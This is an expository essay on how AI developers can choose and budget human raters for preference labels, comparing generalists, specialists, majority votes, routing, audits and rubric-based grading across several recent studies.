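Trained writers initially chose the human version about two and a half to three times as often as the model's. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this preference as six- to eight-fold, which overstates it because their odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the model by the odds of choosing the human, and this squares the usual odds.

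In the instructions-only comparison, kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. Given how often each group chose the model's version, this corresponds to agreement of about 77% among trained writers and 55% among general readers, an average of 66%. The groups' choice rates differ by 31 points on average, so by the earlier formula, agreement between the groups must be at least 0.31², or about ten points, below that average. A trained writer and a general reader would therefore agree on at most about 56% of pairs.

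This shows that the groups judged differently, but not that the trained writers were right. These 28 writers had also written the human versions. None judged their own work, but they may have learned similar ideas about good prose and rewarded one another for following them. They also tended to reject text that an AI detector flagged, and the detector flagged 97% of the versions from models that had only received instructions. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of this tendency.

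Loyalty to colleagues doesn't fully explain the trained writers' choices, because they narrowly preferred the machine's writing once it had been trained on an author's books. They may also have noticed a flaw that general readers would come to dislike. A cliché that seems vivid in one 450-word passage may become tiresome after twenty passages. Researchers could test this by having general readers read many passages and then choose again. If their choices moved towards the trained writers', the trained writers' labels would have predicted what general readers prefer after more reading.

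The general readers' low agreement may reflect varied tastes, as Chakrabarty and colleagues expected, or careless answers. Asking the same people twice would help distinguish these explanations, because a reader with unusual but stable tastes should mostly repeat her choices.

### Judging whether a reply is empathetic

The person who received a reply can provide something close to a reference answer about how it made them feel. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication experts and a larger group of crowdworkers rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The four rating schemes had 21 components in all, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

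The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but the results for individual components support 0.33.) Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 components.

Crowdworkers can rate answers more generously than experts and still give the same preference labels. Suppose an expert gives three answers 3, 4 and 5 points, and a crowdworker gives them 5, 6 and 7. Their weighted kappa, which measures how closely their scores agree, is only 0.25, but they would choose the same answer from every pair.

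But Kumar and colleagues also found that experts and crowdworkers differed on what a reply was doing. When someone answered a personal problem by saying that we all wish things were different, the experts considered the reply dismissive because it treated the problem as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, another thought it validated the person's emotions, and two others thought it encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that experts considered dismissive in that dataset, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

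Experts agreed most when they could point to something in the text, such as a question that invited the person to say more. They were probably more accurate than the crowdworkers on components like this, because anyone can check whether the supporter asked a question.

In one of the schemes, raters judge how far a reply would make the person feel understood or cared for. Average agreement between experts on this scheme was 0.60. On six of its components, Kumar and colleagues could compare the ratings of experts and crowdworkers with those of the people who had received the replies. The median kappa with the recipients' ratings was 0.33 for crowdworkers but only 0.11 for experts. So the experts agreed with one another much more than with the recipients.

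This doesn't prove that crowdworkers understood those people better. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both crowdworkers and recipients may have given high ratings to be polite, which would raise the kappa between them even if they ranked the replies differently. Comparing the rankings would settle this. A recipient's rating also records only how the reply made her feel, and a comforting reply can contain bad advice.

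### Whose standard should count

The argument for letting specialists set the label is that users often can't detect answers that would harm them. But the answers are for users, and experts may value things users neither need nor want, which is an argument for letting users set the label.

A woman asked whether she could add a second drug to her daily prescription. One answer told her clearly, but wrongly, that she could, because the drugs act on different organs. Another answer might read, "Concomitant administration is contraindicated owing to inhibition of hepatic metabolism and consequent accumulation of the first agent." This is correct, but she may not understand that it means no.

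If a pharmacist chooses between a correct warning that patients can't read and a clear but wrong one, she will pick the correct one, whereas a patient will probably pick the wrong one. But the pharmacist might also prefer the unreadable warning to a plain, correct one because it is more precise, and training on her labels could then produce warnings that patients can't read. A patient would have no trouble choosing the plain, correct warning over the unreadable one.

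Each standard therefore fails on one kind of answer, but the failures aren't equally easy to notice. The patient knows when she hasn't understood an answer and can ask for a simpler one, but she can't tell from a clear but wrong answer that she should ask again.

Patients are entitled to take risks, as a defender of the users' standard could reply, but the woman chose the wrong answer because she believed there was no risk. If the pharmacist explained the interaction, she would almost certainly change her label, so correcting the error serves her own standard. A pharmacist's preference for technical detail is a matter of taste, so if the patient hears the reasons for including the detail and still wants the plain warning, her choice should stand.

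Users' informed preferences aren't always enough, because some answers affect other people. A shop owner may be happy with a website that works well and costs little, even after a programmer explains that the site could expose customers' addresses. The customers, who have no say in the label, would bear most of the harm.

For many factual questions, a developer could combine the standards by letting specialists reject wrong or dangerous answers and letting users choose among the rest. This resembles counting preferences only after filtering answers by the harmlessness scores that Elhassan and colleagues collected. Specialists should have to name the error, and a colleague should confirm it. Otherwise, specialists could use the veto to enforce their own style.

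This division doesn't work as well when specialists disagree about what is harmful, or when a choice depends on how much risk a client will accept. A lawyer can tell a tenant how likely she is to lose in court, but can't decide for her whether keeping the dog is worth it. The division also doesn't help when all the answers left after the veto are unreadable. The developer should have someone rewrite one of them, because choosing the least confusing answer still gives the model no example of a clear one.

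## What a correct label costs

Having specialists check every answer for errors would be expensive, but the price of a label is a poor guide to whether the label is worth buying. Suppose a generalist earns $20 an hour and takes six minutes to compare two medical answers, so each label costs $2. A specialist earns $105 an hour and takes 20 minutes because she checks the claims, so each label costs $35, and she is right 85% of the time. The specialist costs about five times as much per hour and 17.5 times as much per label. These figures are invented, but the hourly rates are close to the reported ones.

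The useful figure for comparing raters is the cost of reaching a given accuracy, because the developer can't tell which labels are correct. Dividing price by accuracy doesn't make the comparison much fairer. If the generalist is right 70% of the time, a correct label costs $2.86 from her and $41 from the specialist. But a coin flip would beat both by this measure, because it is free and right half the time.

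Labels look much cheaper when the task is easy. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworker labels on an example cost about £0.41, and a leading commercial model would have cost about $0.36 per example. People can usually tell whether a review is positive, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of a correct label on a drug interaction.

### When more votes help

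For the price of one specialist label, the developer could buy 17 generalist votes on the same pair, with a dollar left over. If each of n raters (an odd number) is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, then:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. With n = 17 and p = 0.7, the majority is right about 96% of the time, so the generalists easily beat the specialist. Seven votes, costing $14, would also beat her.

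But the same 70% average could come from generalists who are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs and 10% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is persuasive. In that case, the developer has to apply the formula to each kind of pair and average the results.

| Votes per pair | Cost | Every pair at 70% | Three-quarters at 90%, the rest at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 70% | 70% |
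| 3 | $6 | 78% | 74% |
| 7 | $14 | 87% | 75% |
| 17 | $34 | 96% | 75% |

In the last column, extra votes lead to correct labels on the ordinary pairs but wrong labels on the misleading ones, so accuracy cannot rise above 75% however many votes are added.

The formula underlies a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why these conditions rarely all hold at once. Voters who never talk to one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods. We can treat their errors as independent if we look only at cases where those influences are the same, but some of those cases will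 mislead most voters.

A developer deciding whether to buy more votes therefore needs to know the share of pairs on which most generalists are wrong, not just their average accuracy. If generalists are right 85% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the other half, their average is 70%, and with enough votes the majority will be right on nearly every pair. If the figures are 95% and 45%, the average is still 70%, but even with many votes the majority will be right on only half the pairs.

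If raters' average accuracy is known to be mediocre, high agreement between them is a warning sign that they are making the same mistakes. Two generalists who are each right on 70% of pairs agree 58% of the time if their errors are independent, but 82% of the time in the example with misleading pairs.

### Many weak labels or a few good ones

The developer could instead spread the 17 votes over 17 pairs, buying one label for each, and rely on training to average out the errors. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between many unreliable labels and fewer good ones in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained Llama 3 8B on two-way classification tasks, such as whether a proposed answer to a common-sense question is right. The good labels were the datasets' own answers, at a notional price of $1 each. The weak labels came from a much smaller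 model, at 10 cents each in the main comparison. They trained Llama on the weak labels first and then on the good ones.

The table shows the best results for this method, averaged over three tasks. The last column is calculated from the mix of labels, assuming the whole budget was spent.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
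| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With very little money, the developer can't afford enough good labels for the model to learn the task, so it does better to buy weak ones. With a medium budget, it should buy both, so that the model learns the task roughly from the weak labels and the good ones correct the result. With enough money, it should buy only good labels. Mallen and Belrose call these three regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. When weak labels cost 50 cents each, the best way to spend $1,025 no longer included buying any.

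Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a broad set of exam questions, between 256 and 1,024 good examples were enough to elicit most of Llama 3 70B's ability, but they didn't do so reliably for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten. This is encouraging for developers who buy specialist labels, but only if the model can already answer the questions and just needs to learn what the task is.

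The experiment is weak evidence about human raters. The weak labels came from a model, so we don't know whether human generalists' mistakes would have the same effect. The good labels were correct by definition, but the specialist in the example is wrong 15% of the time. Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble work that challenges human experts.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar lesson from real preference data. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set hardly improved a reward model, but a model trained on 290,000 pairs from a carefully filtered collection beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. People checked only a small part of the data, which guided the automatic filtering of the rest. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the checking, at $0.10 to $0.70 and no more than five minutes per pair,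 so the result shows the value of checking rather than of professional knowledge.

### A budget test with real specialists

In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) tested how to allocate questions among real specialists. A doctor and four PhD-level researchers annotated questions drawn from recent biomedical papers. Three of the five worked on sepsis and two on cancer. The team set a budget of $100 and notional prices based on typical salary ratios, from 10 cents per question for a junior researcher to 50 cents for the doctor. They then trained Llama 2 7B on the annotations, and GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the trained model's answers captured the main point of the reference answers.

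When the same method chose the questions, the model succeeded on 9.2% of them with randomly assigned experts, 11.4% with the cheapest available expert for each question, and 12.5% with the expert whose publications most closely matched the question. A system that weighed fit, price and variety reached 15.2%. The gap between the cheapest and the closest expert is small, probably because $100 buys five times as many annotations from a junior researcher as from the doctor.

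The test included no generalists, so it can't show whether specialists were worth their price. The experts also worked during their normal paid hours, and they annotated questions rather than choosing between answers. The test does suggest that a developer who has decided to hire specialists can still gain by choosing carefully who gets which question.

### Labelling everything or routing the doubtful pairs

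A developer with 10,000 pairs could pay a specialist to label each one. This is simple and doesn't depend on guessing which pairs are hard. But it would cost $350,000 and take about 3,300 hours, and many of those hours would go to pairs that a generalist judges just as well. It also wouldn't correct errors that the specialists share.

Routing is cheaper. Generalists or a model label everything, and specialists label only the pairs that look doubtful. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), use a reward model to find those pairs:

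1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. For each pair, the researchers calculate how much higher the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o chose. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, so they keep it.
3. If the reward model strongly prefers the other answer, they reverse the label automatically. People label pairs where the reward model's preference is weaker.
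4. A new reward model trains on the labels that people supplied, each counted several times, and on the machine labels that seem safe. The process then repeats.

Xu and colleagues report that having people label a selected 6–7% of pairs matched full human labelling. On a set of chatbot conversations, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs, or roughly 9,700. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less.

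But nobody labelled anything new for this experiment. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from existing datasets and changed many of them. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other. Their motive was reasonable, since the datasets contain many mistakes, and language models trained on the altered labels did somewhat better. But the change probably also made the test easier, because it brought the reference labels into line with one reward model, and the method searches for errors by looking for labels that are unlikely according to another reward model.

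The 6–7% figure is evidence that routing can save effort on everyday conversations and summaries. It doesn't show that specialists need to see only 6–7% of hard medical or legal pairs. Routing also sends people the hardest pairs, so a specialist who is right 85% of the time overall may do worse on them.

Routing fails when the first raters are confidently wrong. In the earlier example, generalists are right 90% of the time on ordinary pairs and 10% on misleading ones. Two generalists disagree on 18% of both kinds of pair (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so sending disagreements to a specialist doesn't pick out the misleading pairs. Suppose the specialist, who averages 85%, is right on 90% of ordinary pairs and 70% of misleading ones, and her errors are independent of the generalists'.

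| Plan for 10,000 pairs | Cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| One generalist per pair | $20,000 | 70% |
| Seventeen generalists per pair | $340,000 | 75% |
| One specialist per pair | $350,000 | 85% |
| Two generalists per pair, with a specialist settling disagreements | $103,000 | 76% |
| A specialist for misleading pairs, one generalist for the rest | $102,500 | 85% |

The last two plans cost almost the same, but the one that routes by type of pair is nine percentage points more accurate. It matches the specialist's accuracy for less than a third of the price. This assumes the developer can recognise misleading pairs in advance, for instance because they all concern drug interactions. If the topic identified only half of these pairs, accuracy would be about 78%.

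Sending the pairs that generalists disagree on to the specialist works better when the generalists' errors are independent. If generalists were right on 70% of every kind of pair, this would give about 85% accuracy for $187,000.

Paying specialists to review more labels can catch errors that narrowly missed being selected for review. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model labelled data and criticised its own labels, and people reviewed the ones it rated most likely to be wrong. The critic missed some mistakes, so reviewing only as many labels as were wrong left a gap in the trained model's accuracy. Adding a 10% buffer of extra reviews nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets. A buffer is less likely to help with a persuasive error, because the model may rank that label among the safest. Also sending specialists a few randomly chosen pairs that the model rated safe might catch such errors.

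### Choosing a specialist by topic

Routing also requires deciding which specialist gets the pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this with four simulated teachers, each reliable on different comparisons. Always choosing the most reliable teacher, rather than choosing one at random, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 in a task where a simulated figure learns to walk. In a task where a cart balances a pole, it raised the average from 396 to 756, though results varied widely between the five runs.

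These gains are an upper estimate, because the program had each teacher's exact reliability on each comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that a developer couldn't know this about real people. Choosing raters by topic also helps little with questions outside everyone's field. For example, neither a cardiologist nor an obstetrician might know enough to judge an answer about a rare heart drug in pregnancy.

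Estimating reliability may not take many labels. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025), a system with about 50 labels from each expert achieved most of the possible gain from choosing when to hand over a case. But at least some of the experts were simulated, and the method assumes that an expert treats similar items consistently. At $35 per label, 50 labels cost $1,750 per specialist. Splitting them across five topics leaves only ten per topic, and a specialist who gets eight of ten right could have a true accuracy from about 49% to 94%.

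### Auditing a sample

In an audit, generalists or a model label everything, and specialists relabel a random sample to estimate how often the labels are wrong. For $7,000, the specialist in the example could relabel 200 pairs. On average, 150 would be ordinary and 50 misleading. She would match the generalist's label on about 123 of the ordinary pairs (82%) and 17 of the misleading ones (34%). If someone had sorted the pairs by type, the developer could see from a gap this large that the misleading ones need a closer look.

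Small audits measure agreement imprecisely. For *One note in three* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems that write clinical notes, a clinician graded the severity of 20 facts and matched the automated grades exactly on 14. The 95% interval for the agreement rate is 48% to 86%. The same rate on 200 facts would narrow it to 63% to 76%. The clinician had also written the grading rubric, so an outsider might have agreed less.

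If 1% of labels approve a lethal dose, even a random audit of 200 pairs has about a 13% chance of including none of them. An audit also corrects only the pairs it samples, so the developer still has to pay for relabelling if the results are bad. An auditor who shares the generalists' mistaken belief will also miss the errors it causes.

Hidden test items continuously audit raters' work. The labelling budget in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) covers a fixed payment for every item, verification of the test items' answers, and a bonus for answering the test items correctly. The bonus matters because raters with AI assistance may simply accept its suggestions.

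### Rubrics that a model applies many times

A specialist can also write down what a good answer needs and leave the scoring to a grading model. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric, not much less than one label from the specialist in the example. A developer who uses a rubric on only one pair saves almost nothing. With 100 model answers to the same question, the rubric can score 50 separate pairs for about 59 cents each, plus the cost of running the grader.

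A model wrote comparable rubrics for about two cents each, and the paper reports that in later experiments these ranked systems about as well as the clinicians' rubrics did. This result is useful for choosing between systems, but it is weaker evidence that a model's rubric will include the unusual warning a specialist would have added.

Rubrics can be reused for purposes very different from their original one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) took 41,180 criteria from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, and had GPT-4.1 apply them to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Paying physicians to write that many criteria again would have been very expensive. In a check against physicians' verdicts, the grader's macro-F1 was 0.707, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 averages how well the grader identifies criteria that answers meet and criteria they don't.

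The check covered only the 34 general criteria that many HealthBench conversations share, applied to chatbot answers. In the new study, about 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and the graded texts were search summaries. The grader may have done as well on these, but the check doesn't show whether it did.

The form of a rubric affects how closely a model grader agrees with specialists. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a model grader's agreement with six health experts had a kappa of 0.43 when it used an existing set of general principles and 0.79 when it used a set of small yes-or-no questions. The result is more convincing because these experts had not helped to build the rubric.

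*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models checking clinical notes tend to miss omissions. Two successive versions of one model also agreed poorly on how serious the errors were (kappa 0.18). A written rubric changed the grades substantially and made them harsher. In *One note in three*, the clinician accepted only three of the seven facts that the automated graders had marked critical. The specialist should therefore grade a sample of answers herself, including some with an important warning removed.

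### A pilot before the main purchase

All of these plans depend on error rates that the developer doesn't know at the start. Research on labelling budgets has the same difficulty. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) uses a small labelled set to decide which kind of label to buy for the rest. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) compares cheap overall ratings with expensive ratings on each criterion. In its simplified model, the best mix depends on how raters combine the criteria into an overall rating, which the developer has to estimate while collecting the data.

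A pilot could go as follows:

1. Collect about 200 pairs with reference answers, including at least 50 of each important type. They should contain convincing wrong answers from the model that the developer wants to train.
2. Have two generalists and two specialists label every pair separately, under the time limits and with the tools they would have in the real work. Record how long each label takes.
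3. For each group and type of pair, calculate label accuracy, agreement and cost.
4. Choose a plan for each type separately.

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers labelled each comparison in the MultiPref dataset. They gave separate preferences for truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the dataset includes the time they took. A developer would need to add reference answers to find out which group was right.

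At the example's prices, the labels for 200 pairs cost $14,800. The reference answers would cost $63,000 if three specialists each spent an hour on every one. Existing databases, official answers or program tests can reduce that cost, but questions that already have a recorded answer may be easier than the rest.

| Result for a type of pair | Plan |
|---|---|
| Generalists are accurate enough | One generalist label, with occasional audits |
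| Generalists are usually right, but their errors vary | More generalist votes, or a specialist for disagreements |
| Most generalists choose the wrong answer | Specialists for every pair of this type |
| Specialists are often wrong too | More time, better tools or several specialists working together |
| The same question will produce many answers | A specialist's rubric, if the model grader also passes the pilot |

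Fifty pairs are enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 10%, but not 55% from 45%. For types with accuracy near 50%, the developer should label more pilot pairs before buying votes in bulk. The developer should also repeat the pilot when the model changes, because a newer model may make mistakes that the generalists haven't seen.
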